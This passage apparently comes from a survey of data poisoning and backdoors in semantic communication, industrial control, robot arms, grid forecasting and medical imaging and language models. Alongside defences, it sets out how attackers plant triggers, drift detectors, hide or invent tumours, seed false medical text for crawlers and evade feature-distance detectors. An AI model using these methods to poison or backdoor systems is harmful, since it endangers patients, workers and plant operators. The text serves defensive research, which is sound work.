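An attacker who wants to stop a production line could take some normal recordings that contain a faint hum and label them as faults. When the attacker later plays the hum near the machine, the decoder reports a fault, the controller stops the line, and the factory loses output until somebody finds that nothing is broken. The boundary example suggests this may be easier than hiding a fault, at least for a classifier trained on labelled faults, because few genuine examples contradict the false ones.

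This chain has less experimental support than missed faults. Jean and Kuniyilh define a false-alarm attack, but their main experiment tests an attack that makes real faults look normal. None of the studies here measures how much a poisoned model would reduce production.

There is better evidence on what happens once false alarms arrive. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) found that false alerts at levels of 1% to 16% substantially delayed the investigation of genuine ones. Those were security alerts, and poisoned training data may not have caused them, but the same arithmetic would apply to machine faults. If alerts arrive at random at a rate of $\eta$ per hour, and a team can investigate an average of $\mu$ per hour, the simplest queueing model gives an average wait of

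$$W=\frac{\eta}{\mu(\mu-\eta)}$$

If a team can handle ten alerts an hour and receives eight, each alert waits 24 minutes on average. Adding 1.5 false alerts an hour, about 16% of the new total, increases the average wait to 1.9 hours. False alerts could therefore help an attacker hide a real fault without changing how the model classifies it.

### Wrong control actions

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of physical effects, using two real robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm. The arms learned to sort and pack small items from operators' demonstrations. The attacker altered five demonstrations, or 10% of the training set, by placing an ordinary workshop object in view and changing the movement so that the arm dropped an item while lifting it.

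The attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs with the object present, and the arms completed 37 of 40 tasks correctly when the object was absent. The threat model is one of the more realistic ones because the attacker changes only the data. The experiment does not compare these arms with ones trained on clean demonstrations, so a small loss in normal performance could have gone unnoticed.

The arms' cameras fed the controller with no semantic link between them. An encoder that sends only what the task needs might remove the trigger by discarding an irrelevant object in the corner. But if the encoder was trained on the same poisoned demonstrations, it could learn to treat the object as relevant and keep it. An experiment with a semantic link could show which happens.

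*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces how an attack on a forecasting model affects the operation of simulated power networks. The attack, GridTroj, plants a backdoor in a model that forecasts quantities such as solar output. A program uses the forecast to plan the network's operation, and the researchers then test the plan against the actual values in the data.

| Task | Cost above the best possible plan, clean model | With GridTroj | Voltage violations, clean model | With GridTroj |
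|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Coordinated control | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The figures are averages over four standard test networks. In the voltage-control task, the "cost" includes penalties for unsafe voltages as well as lost power, so the 87.3% figure does not measure an increase in electricity bills.

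In one case, the trigger made the model forecast too much solar power. The batteries did not charge enough beforehand, so the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt the charging of electric vehicles. The settings of the voltage-regulating transformer and capacitors did not change, so a false forecast need not affect every decision based on it. When Chen, Xie and colleagues assumed that the network could not reduce vehicle charging in real time, the planning program found no workable solution.

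The paper describes the attacker as having no access to the forecasting model's internal details, but the attack procedure trains the model and the trigger generator in turn, which looks more like control of training. The forecasts cover a day in 15-minute steps, which could give human operators time to notice an implausible plan, whereas a robot arm gives them no such opportunity.

Semantic networks could also delay a control action. Sofia proposes giving every message an importance score that affects its error protection, priority and choice of server. A safety alert wrongly marked as unimportant may arrive too late or not at all. A poisoned encoder might learn to give certain alerts low scores, even if it describes the danger correctly. Sofia also warns that a compromised device could mark every message as critical, and notes that nobody has tested how well the design tolerates such errors.

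### Slow drift accepted as normal

Pumps wear and filters clog, so operators retrain detectors on recent data. An attacker can exploit this retraining by introducing false readings gradually. In a water plant, a compromised sensor could report slightly lower levels before each retraining until the detector classified a very low reading as normal. The sensor could then report that a full tank was nearly empty. The controller would keep the inflow open, and the tank would overflow without an alarm.

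Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this on recorded SWaT data. Their detector predicts sensor values and raises an alarm only if the largest prediction error across the sensors stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive readings. The attacker controls one sensor, knows everything about the detector, and moves the sensor's false values towards those of the final attack in the largest steps that do not raise an alarm.

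When the detector analysed sequences of two readings, this method succeeded for all seven chosen attacks, using one to 11 poisoned sequences. With sequences of 30 readings, it succeeded for six of the seven but needed five to 39 poisoned sequences. A lower alarm threshold also made poisoning harder, and Kravchik and colleagues found that they could reduce it to 0.05, a quarter of the default, without causing false alarms. The researchers simulated the attacks by altering recorded data, so no tank overflowed.

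*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found suitable poison for only four of ten SWaT attacks, and concluded that detectors based on physical processes are hard to manipulate. This result may depend on the poisoning method. Neither of the paper's algorithms could find poison for one of the attacks at a threshold of 0.1, but Kravchik and colleagues' stepwise method succeeded for the same attack at that threshold. Kravchik and colleagues also modelled only three or four sensors at a time, which might have left fewer related readings to contradict the false one.

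A simple model shows why honest readings matter. Suppose a detector accepts readings within a distance $r$ of its centre $c$, and each retraining moves the centre to the average of the accepted readings. Honest readings are all 0, and an attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the data, always at the upper limit $c+r$. The centre stops moving when

$$c=\nu(c+r),\qquad c=\frac{\nu r}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who controls a tenth of the data can move the centre by only $r/9$. An attacker who controls more than half can move it so far that the detector starts rejecting honest readings. The rise in false alarms would reveal the shift, and *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) recommends stopping automatic updates when the false-alarm rate passes a set limit.

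This protection is weaker for a single industrial sensor. An attacker who controls the sensor supplies all its readings, so $\nu=1$ and there are no honest readings to limit the centre's movement or trigger false alarms. The operator then needs other evidence, such as the flow into and out of the tank. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar drift in semantic systems, where poisoned updates gradually change how an encoder represents its data. The SWaT experiments did not include a semantic encoder.

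### What safety interlocks prevent

A safety interlock is a separate device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the main controller commands. For instance, a float switch wired directly to a pump can cut the pump's power when a tank is nearly full. It would stop the overflow described above even if the sensor, decoder and detector all failed. If the switch fails to act one time in 100, the attack causes an overflow about one time in 100, provided the attacker cannot also tamper with the switch. The SWaT poisoning experiments did not include interlocks, so their results are not estimates of how often a protected plant would flood.

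Interlocks also restrict what an attacker can make a robot do. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues point out that industrial arms may reject or stop movements that exceed limits on speed, torque or contact force, so the attacker had to choose a movement within those limits. A poisoned controller could still drop a part, put it in the wrong container or insert a battery the wrong way round, since all of these can be physically normal movements. Interlocks are therefore much better at preventing collisions and excess pressure than defective products.

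Safeguards protect against a poisoned semantic model only if they work independently of it. A light barrier that cuts a robot's power when somebody breaks the beam does not use the model, but a software rule that stops the robot when the decoder reports a person relies on it. Sofia's design includes a useful fallback for critical messages, in which a device sends a simple stop command that needs no semantic model. The fallback activates when no available option meets the limits on delay, energy and model age. A poisoned model can meet all three limits, so the fallback may not activate. If the model's encoder fails to recognise a person, the device may never create the critical message.

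An interlock can also partly serve an attacker's aim, because cutting power to a pump may stop production. But repeated stops would probably lead engineers to compare the float switch with the reported water level, which would expose the false sensor.

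## Failures in healthcare

A patient whose scan wrongly looks healthy has no protection comparable to the interlocks that industrial plants can fit to block dangerous actions. In the paper that introduced CT-BA, Wan and colleagues describe a hospital that sends CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) over a semantic link. A backdoor reproduces normal scans accurately but hides tumours, so the doctors who receive the scans make the wrong decision.

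This example comes from the paper's introduction, and none of the paper's tests used medical images. CT-BA replaces every picture sent over the trigger channel with one fixed image, so several patients in a row would appear to have the same scan, which a radiologist would probably notice. To hide a tumour convincingly, the decoder would have to rebuild the patient's own scan and change only the diseased part. CSBA makes a similar change when it removes an object from a street scene, but its tests concern vehicles.

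Semantic transmission of medical scans is itself at an early stage. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *DiSC-Med*, knew of only one earlier system for it. They note that a standard CT scan takes four to seven minutes to send at 1 megabit per second, a typical rate in remote healthcare. Their system compresses scans about 51-fold, which would cut that to between five and eight seconds. It works in four steps:

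1. The sender's software labels the organs in each slice of the scan and traces their edges.
2. It thins out these two maps and transmits them instead of the scan.
3. The receiver enlarges the maps and removes noise.
4. A diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn random noise into realistic images, generates CT slices that fit the maps.

The receiver never gets the original grey values, so the texture inside an organ comes largely from what the diffusion model learned in training. A small tumour that appears in neither map could be missing from the rebuilt scan even without an attack. Guo, Zheng and colleagues trained the diffusion model on scans from ten patients and tested it on six. They measured how well a program could outline organs in the rebuilt scans, but did not test tumours or attacks.

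Poison could enter such a system through the diffusion model or the organ-labelling network. *StealthMark* (2026), which uses a harmless backdoor to prove who owns a medical model, cites earlier work showing that organ-labelling networks are highly vulnerable to backdoors.

The experiments below test separate parts of the communication chain, such as a classifier, a radiologist looking at a false scan, or a language model that gives medical answers. None of them attacks a semantic link that carries medical images.

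### Missed findings

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, planted a backdoor in a small network that classifies chest X-rays as normal or pneumonia. The attacker can change training examples but not the loss function, the network's design or the training code. Tamang put a white square of nine pixels in the corner of some pneumonia images and relabelled them as normal. The table shows averages over five training runs.

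| Share of training images poisoned | Approximate number | Pneumonia images with the square read as normal | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| 1% | 47 | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| 5% | 235 | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 471 | 100% | 75.6% |

An insider could plausibly relabel 47 images, and the loss of accuracy would not reveal the attack. But the X-rays are only 28 by 28 pixels, and they never passed through a semantic encoder. They are the same size as the digits in the 2022 demonstration, where a nine-pixel mark survived a learned encoder and a noisy channel. Repeating that demonstration with these X-rays would be an easy first test of a poisoned medical link.

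The number of poisoned images an attacker would need in a larger dataset is less certain. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model regardless of the size of its dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) also treats the absolute number of poisoned samples as what matters. Both cite the language-model experiments in which 250 documents were enough.

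There is less evidence for medical images. Most of the imaging figures that Abtahi and colleagues give come from general image benchmarks. In Tamang's experiments, attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time with 47 poisoned X-rays and 91.7% of the time with 500 poisoned images in the much larger CIFAR-10 dataset. The two tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but these results are not evidence that the same number of poisoned images works for every dataset.

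Pooling data can also dilute poison from a single source. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 50 hospitals that each contribute 20,000 images, with 250 poisoned ones coming from an insider at one hospital. The poison makes up 0.025% of the pooled data, which they consider invisible to statistical checks, but about 1.2% of that hospital's contribution. A random sample of 200 images would contain two or three poisoned ones on average if drawn from that hospital's data, and probably none if drawn from the pool. Inspection is therefore much more likely to catch the poison before the data leave the hospital, provided the inspector can recognise it.

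Abtahi and colleagues describe a federated learning scenario in which one of 20 to 50 hospitals sends poisoned updates and the shared model starts to misclassify rare cancers at every hospital. They give a success rate of at least 60% for an attack by one participant with 250 poisoned samples. Their main source for this figure is about fine-tuning a single language model, so it is weak evidence about hospitals that share an image model.

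Rare cancers would also be hard for robust aggregation to handle, because a specialist hospital's honest updates would look as unusual as those from the mountain cameras that recorded snow.

A doctor could catch a classifier's mistake by looking at the scan, unless the scan itself has been falsified. *CT-GAN* (2019) measured how well radiologists read falsified scans. The attack software finds a lung nodule (a small round growth), cuts out a cube around it, blanks the centre and uses a neural network to fill in healthy-looking tissue. It can also add a nodule. Three radiologists, with two to seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them.

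The radiologists saw no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the attack software had erased it. A prize-winning cancer-screening program missed 57 of the 61 erased nodules. By the study's averages, warning the radiologists about the attack reduced the success rate of erasing cancers only from 95.8% to 90%.

This software alters finished scans and does not poison training data. Encrypting the hospital's internal network would stop it from changing scans in transit but would not affect a backdoor in a decoder. The experiment shows that a neural network can hide a tumour well enough to deceive a specialist, but it does not show that an attacker could train a compressed semantic link to do this while still handling other scans normally.

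### Invented findings

A poisoned decoder could also add a tumour to a healthy patient's scan. In the same experiment, the radiologists reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules. They agreed that all the added nodules needed some follow-up and that about a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy (the removal of tissue for testing). A warning helped more here than with erased tumours, reducing the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 70%. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of the fakes.

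Invented findings are easier to correct than missed ones because they lead to more tests, while a missed tumour usually leads to none. A biopsy of an invented tumour would find no cancer, and a few such cases might prompt the hospital to examine its software. But a repeat scan would be a poor check if it went through the same decoder and the trigger was still present. For example, if the trigger was linked to one scanner, the false tumour would reappear whenever the patient returned to that scanner.

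### Wrong triage, alerts and advice

Some hospitals may use a model only to decide the order in which radiologists read scans. Suppose a radiologist has 30 scans waiting and each takes ten minutes to read, about as long as the radiologists in the *CT-GAN* experiment needed. A backdoor that moves a scan showing a brain haemorrhage from the front of the queue to the back delays it by nearly five hours. The radiologist may still read it correctly, so a hospital that measured only diagnostic accuracy would find no error.

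In remote monitoring, a home heart monitor with a semantic encoder might send a few features instead of the complete trace. If poisoned training taught the encoder to represent a dangerous rhythm as a normal one, the server would raise no alert and have no trace for a doctor to review. False alerts could also do harm by delaying the response to genuine ones, as in the factory example. These are inferences from how such systems work, not measured failures.

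Abtahi and colleagues describe two related scenarios. In one, an attacker alters 300 to 500 records from past crises, so a model that allocates intensive-care beds gives certain groups lower priority. In the other, 200 to 500 paid actors visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software transcribes the visits into the medical records, and the health system later trains its models on those records. The actors would cost between $20,000 and $200,000. Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence in both scenarios and say the fake visits have no precedent. A simple text search might reveal hundreds of patients repeating the same trigger phrase.

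Experimental evidence is better for poisoned medical advice. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by putting false medical text into a copy of the Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, corrupting 0.001% of the training data increased harmful answers by 4.8% but did not change scores on standard language benchmarks.

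The attack needs no trigger and no access to the model's developer. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, an attacker could hide fake articles in invisible code on web pages and wait for an automated program to collect them. One of the team's examples was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The researchers also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a medical knowledge graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, although about a fifth of its warnings were false. The checker does not depend on the model, but anyone who could edit the graph could weaken the check.

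An attacker with access to a finished model can alter it directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights can insert false medical facts while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. The tests used 1,025 false facts. This attack resembles one by a malicious server operator who alters the shared model, rather than one by a user who uploads bad data.

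Some medical models also look up reference cases. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that plants slightly altered images in the store these models consult. In tests on five datasets, the model retrieved planted items more often as their share grew, and the increase was noticeable even when the share was small. The attack resembles planting a false entry in a shared knowledge base, except that the model and the store do not communicate over a radio link.

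Zhang and colleagues describe newer designs for semantic links in which a language model helps to send compact cues and rebuilds a full message from them. If a model that had learned a false fact in training served as the decoder, it could insert that fact when expanding a short code into a complete clinical note. The 4.8% increase would not be a good estimate of how often this happened, because the researchers measured answers to prompts, not the reconstruction of notes.

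### Harm confined to one patient group or scanner

Suppose a model detects 95% of tumours, and a backdoor then hides every tumour in scans from one scanner, which supplies 2% of tumour cases. The overall sensitivity, meaning the share of tumours detected, becomes

$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.931$$

or 93.1%. Ordinary variation could easily mask this drop. In a year with 200 tumours, the hospital would normally expect ten misses, give or take about three. The backdoor raises the expected number to about 14.

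Counting missed tumours separately for each scanner, like the per-user counts suggested earlier, would reveal much more, because the results would show that all of the roughly four tumours imaged on the affected scanner were missed. This requires the hospital to know which scanner produced each image and someone to check the results for such small groups.

The trigger could be a faint noise pattern that the scanner leaves in its images, or a label it prints in a corner. A channel trigger could instead confine the harm to certain places. If a decoder failed only when the signal was poor, most of the errors would occur at clinics with the weakest connections, which might well be the remote clinics that rely most on telemedicine.

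In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) used 26,684 chest X-rays to test how mislabelling could harm patient groups chosen by sex, age or both. They relabelled between 5% and 100% of one group's pneumonia images as showing no disease, but left the images unchanged. As the proportion of false labels grew, the model missed a larger share of pneumonia cases in the targeted group than in patients overall.

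Kulkarni and colleagues scored each group's vulnerability by how steeply this gap grew. The score was 3.91 for women, 3.59 for men and 3.85 for patients under 20, but only 0.94 for those aged 40 to 60. The attack also affected patients similar to the targets. For example, targeting people aged 60 to 80 affected those aged 40 to 60 as well.

The harm carried over to patients from other hospitals. On two outside datasets, the scores for women were 3.18 and 3.12. But those datasets contained no children, and the attack on patients under 20 did not show up. A hospital that bought such a model could test it on hundreds of thousands of outside X-rays and still miss the problem.

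Kulkarni and colleagues call the attack undetectable because it leaves the model's overall performance intact. This is plausible only for small groups, such as the patients of a single scanner, or for small amounts of false labelling. If women made up 40% of pneumonia cases and the model's sensitivity for them halved from 95% while its sensitivity for men stayed the same, overall sensitivity would fall by 19 points, which any competent test would reveal. The vulnerability score does not show whether overall performance stayed intact, because it measures a gap between results.

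However, false validation labels would make the attack harder to detect. Kulkarni and colleagues put false labels in both the training data and the validation data that developers use to monitor the model. When the model missed pneumonia in the targeted group, many of its errors would match the false labels and be counted as correct. Developers need a separate test set whose labels the attacker could not alter.

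### Medical review, privacy rules and late diagnoses

Clinician review is a safeguard when clinicians can see the original scan. A radiologist who reads the scan before looking at the model's answer can catch a missed tumour, whatever caused the error.

A clinic with a semantic link could send a compressed version of a scan for an urgent first look and the complete scan afterwards. On the link that Guo, Zheng and colleagues describe, the complete scan would arrive within about seven minutes. That delay could matter for a stroke but hardly for a slow-growing tumour. A program at the hospital could also compare the two versions and report any large local difference.

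Late diagnoses delay the scanner check. The affected scanner handles four tumours a year, or one every three months. A hospital with 50 scanners might wait for three misses in a row before it acted, because at least one scanner would often have two in a row by chance. If each missed tumour came to light a year after its scan, the hospital would learn of the third miss after 21 months. By then, the attack would have hidden seven patients' tumours.

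Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and possibly years where hospitals share models or privacy rules limit checks. These estimates are expert judgements, not measurements. Karolinska Institutet (2026), where some of the researchers work, also warns that problems may become visible only after harm has accumulated.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws, mainly HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe, make coordinated attacks harder to detect because investigators need to compare records across patients and hospitals. They acknowledge that both laws allow some processing for healthcare operations and security. They attribute part of the difficulty to paperwork and to hospitals' fear of breaking the rules, which leads many to avoid large-scale searches for anomalies.

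Some useful checks need little personal data. A hospital can count misses for each scanner from records it already holds, and several hospitals could compare those counts without exchanging scans. Small counts need care, since a figure based on four patients might identify one of them. Checking another hospital's training images is much harder, and federated learning is attractive to hospitals because it avoids sharing those images.

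None of these studies documents a real case in which poisoned training data harmed patients, and Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are not documented incidents. However, Tamang notes that the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 American healthcare organisations, named model poisoning as a threat in guidance published in November 2025.

An attack might be mistaken for ordinary bias. Abtahi and colleagues cite a kidney-function formula whose adjustment for race delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until its removal in 2022. The adjustment was not an attack, and it was visible in the formula. A similar bias inside a neural network would be harder to find because it would not appear as an explicit term.

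## Detecting poisoned samples and suppressing triggers

A backdoor is not written explicitly anywhere in a neural network, so defences rely on indirect signs. An operator can screen data before training, examine and repair the trained model, or treat each picture during use. The choice depends mostly on the operator's access to the data and the model. A federated server receives no pictures, so it relies on the aggregation rules described earlier.

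### Before training: distance from trusted samples

The detector that Wei and colleagues published in 2025 screens users' uploads before the operator retrains the model on them:

1. The operator runs 10,000 trusted images through the encoder $E$ and averages their features to get a baseline $\bar v$.
2. It measures how far each trusted image lies from the baseline, and uses those distances to set a threshold.
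3. It encodes each uploaded image and measures its distance in the same way.
4. It removes every upload beyond the threshold and retrains on the rest.

The distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(E(x)-\bar v)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(E(x)-\bar v)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the trusted features, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are independent, the formula measures each feature's difference from the baseline in standard deviations. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1. An image that differs from the baseline by 5 units in only the first feature has a distance of 0.5, while the same difference in only the second gives a distance of 5.

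Wei and colleagues tried three thresholds: twice the mean distance of the trusted images, the maximum distance, and a percentile. The table converts their results on MNIST digits into counts per 10,000 uploads. The second row is an extrapolation that assumes the same false-alarm rate as the first.

| Threshold | Poisoned share | Poisoned images | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the mean | 5% | 500 | 500 | 354 |
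| Twice the mean | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | about 370 |
| 98th percentile | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 94 |
| Maximum | 5% | 500 | 398 | about 1 expected |

At 5% poison, the mean-based threshold found every poisoned image and had an accuracy of 96.46%. The other 3.54% were clean images that it wrongly flagged, so about 41% of the flagged images were clean. At 0.1% poison, with the same false-positive rate, about 97% would be. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate at 5% poison and 99.9% accurate at 0.1%.

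Whether this matters depends on what the operator does with flagged images. Deleting 370 spare digits loses almost nothing, but having a radiologist review 370 scans to find ten bad ones is expensive. Deletion is also risky when unusual data are valuable. In the earlier factory example, with 990 normal readings and ten faults, the faults are furthest from the average, so the filter might delete the examples the model most needs.

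Grouping the flags by uploader would help. If one user supplied all ten poisoned images among 100 uploads, that user would have about 13 flagged images, compared with an average of fewer than four for an honest user. If false alarms were independent, only about one honest user in 10,000 would reach 13. They are probably not independent, since one person's odd handwriting could set off many flags. A high count would therefore justify inspecting the images but would not prove an attack.

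The maximum-based threshold avoids nearly all false alarms, but it found only 79.54% of the poisoned images when 5% of the images were poisoned. Its published accuracy of 99.13% cannot be right if that share is correct, because the 102 missed images alone are 1.02% of the total, more than the 0.87% error that the accuracy implies. The figures for 10% poison conflict in the same way. As in the 2022 demonstration, the stated share may refer only to images of the digit under attack.

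This threshold is also fragile, since a single strange image in the trusted set can raise it for everybody. A percentile is much less sensitive to one such image. Wei and colleagues prefer the 98th percentile, which caught all the poisoned samples at every poisoning rate they tested.

The measurements cover only detection, so accuracy and recall (the share of poisoned images found) do not show whether the 102 missed images would still plant the backdoor. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, as it seems to for language models, removing four-fifths of them might not prevent the backdoor.

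### Why handwritten digits are an easy test

The detector probably performs better on MNIST than it would on more varied images. The edges of an MNIST image are nearly always black, so a watermark there creates a pattern that honest images never contain, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies changes in features that normally stay constant. A watermark would likely stand out less in the corner of a street photograph, which can contain almost anything. Wei and colleagues leave other trigger patterns, audio and video to future work.

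The trusted images are also hard to collect, because they must be free of poison and cover the variety of honest images the system will meet. Otherwise, the detector will flag honest images that are unlike the trusted ones, such as a snowy road. An operator can't solve this by collecting trusted images from the same users whose uploads it wants to check, since those images may be poisoned too.

The detector also uses only the picture, not its label. If an attacker relabels an ordinary 4 as a 1 without adding a mark, the picture's features and distance don't change. An operator could catch some of these images by keeping a separate baseline for each digit and measuring each upload's distance from the baseline for its labelled digit. That would need enough trusted examples of every category, which are hard to get for rare faults and cancers.

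For reconstruction, Zhou and colleagues propose a simpler precaution against BASS, their visible-square attack. The sender keeps both the pictures and the targets during training, so it can check that they match. Training therefore runs in a U shape. The signal goes from the sender through the channel and most of the receiver's network, then back over an error-free link to the sender, which completes the calculation, compares the result with the correct picture and returns the gradients. Zhou and colleagues did not simulate this scheme, and it would need a reliable return link throughout training. It also does not protect against an attack by the sender.

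### Attackers who know the detector

A watermark moves an image's features by an offset $u$. For an image that would otherwise lie at the baseline, the distance becomes $\sqrt{u^{T}\Sigma^{-1}u}$, which depends on the direction of the offset as well as its size. A shift of 3 units adds six standard deviations along a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.3 along a feature with a standard deviation of 10. An attacker who knows the encoder can search for a watermark that mainly shifts features with large standard deviations.

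If such a trigger resembles ordinary variation, such as a slight slant in the handwriting, many clean images will contain something similar with correct labels. These images will counteract the poisoned ones in training, and some may set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker therefore needs a mark ordinary enough to escape detection but distinctive enough for the model to learn. None of the experiments on Wei and colleagues' detector measures how wide the range of such marks is.

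El Alami and Rawat (2025), in *Adaptive hybrid convolutional neural network-autoencoder framework for backdoor detection*, argue that fixed similarity thresholds are ineffective against attackers who adapt and leave the network's hidden layers unexamined. Their detector combines an image-recognition network with an autoencoder, adjusts its threshold as it runs and inspects activity in the hidden layers. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was more accurate than the alternatives they tested, including a plain autoencoder, and attacks succeeded much less often.

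If an adjustable threshold follows the incoming data, an attacker could upload images just inside it, wait for it to move outwards, and repeat, much like the compromised sensor that slowly retrained the water-plant detector. Anchoring the threshold to a fixed trusted set would prevent this but would also bring back some of the rigidity that El Alami and Rawat wanted to avoid. Researchers would need to test the adaptive detector against an attacker who optimises against it to find out whether this attack would work.

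Attackers who control training have far more freedom to hide a backdoor. One term in SemBugger's training loss keeps the features of triggered and clean images apart, which should make the backdoor easier to detect. An attacker could weaken or reverse that term. The buyer of the finished model would then be measuring distances between features with an encoder that the attacker had trained to make those distances look normal.

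### On the finished model: reconstructing the trigger

Many defences for trained models come from work on classifiers, where the attacker has few possible targets. A common method is to take each label and search for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to every image. In a digit classifier, if nine of the labels need large changes and the tenth needs only a small patch, the patch is probably a trigger.

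A semantic decoder has no such list. Its output is a whole picture, and the attacker could have chosen any picture at all, so the search has no obvious target. Zhou and colleagues get around this by looking at the encoder. When BASS is active, the system throws away the content of the sender's picture, so different pictures with the same trigger should produce nearly the same features. They search for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern covers, that bring this about:

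$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{k\ne j}\big\lVert E(x'_k)-E(x'_j)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert m\rVert,\qquad x'_k=(1-m)\,x_k+m\,\Delta$$

The first term rewards patterns that make the encoder produce similar outputs for different pictures. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises patterns that cover too much of the picture, because a pattern that hides everything makes any two pictures identical. The printed formulas invert the mask in one place, which would give a perfect score for hiding the whole picture, so the version above follows the written explanation.

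On MNIST, the recovered pattern activated the backdoor. This is encouraging because the method needs no knowledge of the attacker's target. Zhou and colleagues show an example but don't report a success rate or how often the search finds a false but convincing trigger in a clean model.

The method depends on the features of triggered samples collapsing. In *CSBA*, the attack that removes an object from a street scene, two triggered scenes produce two different images, so their features should stay apart. SemBugger generates a different pattern for each image, which a single $\Delta$ may not capture. The channel trigger of Wan and colleagues adds no pattern to the image.

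Activation clustering, another method for classifiers, is similarly hard to apply to reconstruction, which has no labels to sort by. The method takes all the training examples with one label and checks whether the network's activations divide them into two groups, such as real 1s and relabelled 4s. Zhou and colleagues add that poisoned and clean activations are hard to separate in a semantic system, even when the attacker's target comes from a different kind of dataset.

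### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning removes parts of the network that ordinary inputs hardly activate, on the theory that a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. Zhou and colleagues prune only the encoder, so that the decoder can still reconstruct images. They rank the encoder's filters by median response strength across the training images and remove the lowest-ranked first. If fewer than half of the images are poisoned, the median reflects clean data, so a filter that responds only to the trigger ranks low.

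The harder problem is deciding when to stop pruning, because removing too few filters leaves the backdoor in place and removing too many degrades clean images. Zhou and colleagues prune by increasing amounts and record how much the features of 2,000 training images change. They treat the 2% that change most as probably poisoned and the 2% that change least as probably clean, and use these two groups to sort the remaining images. The features of the suspected images change sharply at first and settle once the backdoor is gone, so the method stops pruning at that point.

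In the two reported cases, apparently MNIST and CIFAR-10 in that order, performance on clean images fell by 2.2% and 2.1%. Performance on triggered images recovered to 67.8% and 99.98%.

If these percentages refer to PSNR, the measure in the accompanying plots, they understate the changes because decibels are logarithmic. For a clean MNIST image at about 27 dB, a 2.2% drop is 0.6 dB, or roughly 15% more squared error. A recovery to 67.8% would mean about 18 dB, with roughly seven times the squared error of a clean image. The MNIST receiver would no longer show the attacker's 5, but its copy of the real digit might still be poor.

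This method doesn't require a clean dataset, so it is useful where Wei and colleagues' detector is not. It does assume that the defender controls training and can examine all the training data, including the poisoned samples. A buyer who has only the model could not find the bend in the curve without some triggered images. Sorting became less accurate as the share of poisoned samples rose, because pruning then removed more filters that had ordinary uses.

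Yang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no defence had been designed specifically for backdoors in semantic communication. However, Zhou and colleagues had already proposed three, in a paper that Yang and colleagues cite for its attack.

Fine-tuning instead trains the finished model further on trusted data to try to remove the backdoor. The closest evidence comes from *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which studies a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Like a semantic decoder, this network has thousands of outputs instead of one. The backdoor, planted by poisoning 20% of the training images, makes the network label cars as road.

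Pruning 30 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer lowered the success rate of the basic attack by only 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, and significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning for ten passes over 15% of the clean training images almost removed the basic attack, but two stronger versions remained partly effective, with success rates falling by about 0.35 and 0.6.

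Fine-tuning therefore looks more promising than pruning for networks with detailed outputs, although the results depend heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Nobody has run the equivalent test on BASS, SemBugger or CT-BA. An operator with trusted pictures could do so easily, since the reconstruction part of a semantic encoder's training needs no labels.

### Testing a decoder with noise

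Most of these methods fail against channel triggers because the encoder runs before the signal reaches the channel, so it cannot detect the trigger. The attacker's picture must come from the decoder, so pruning the encoder should leave the backdoor intact.

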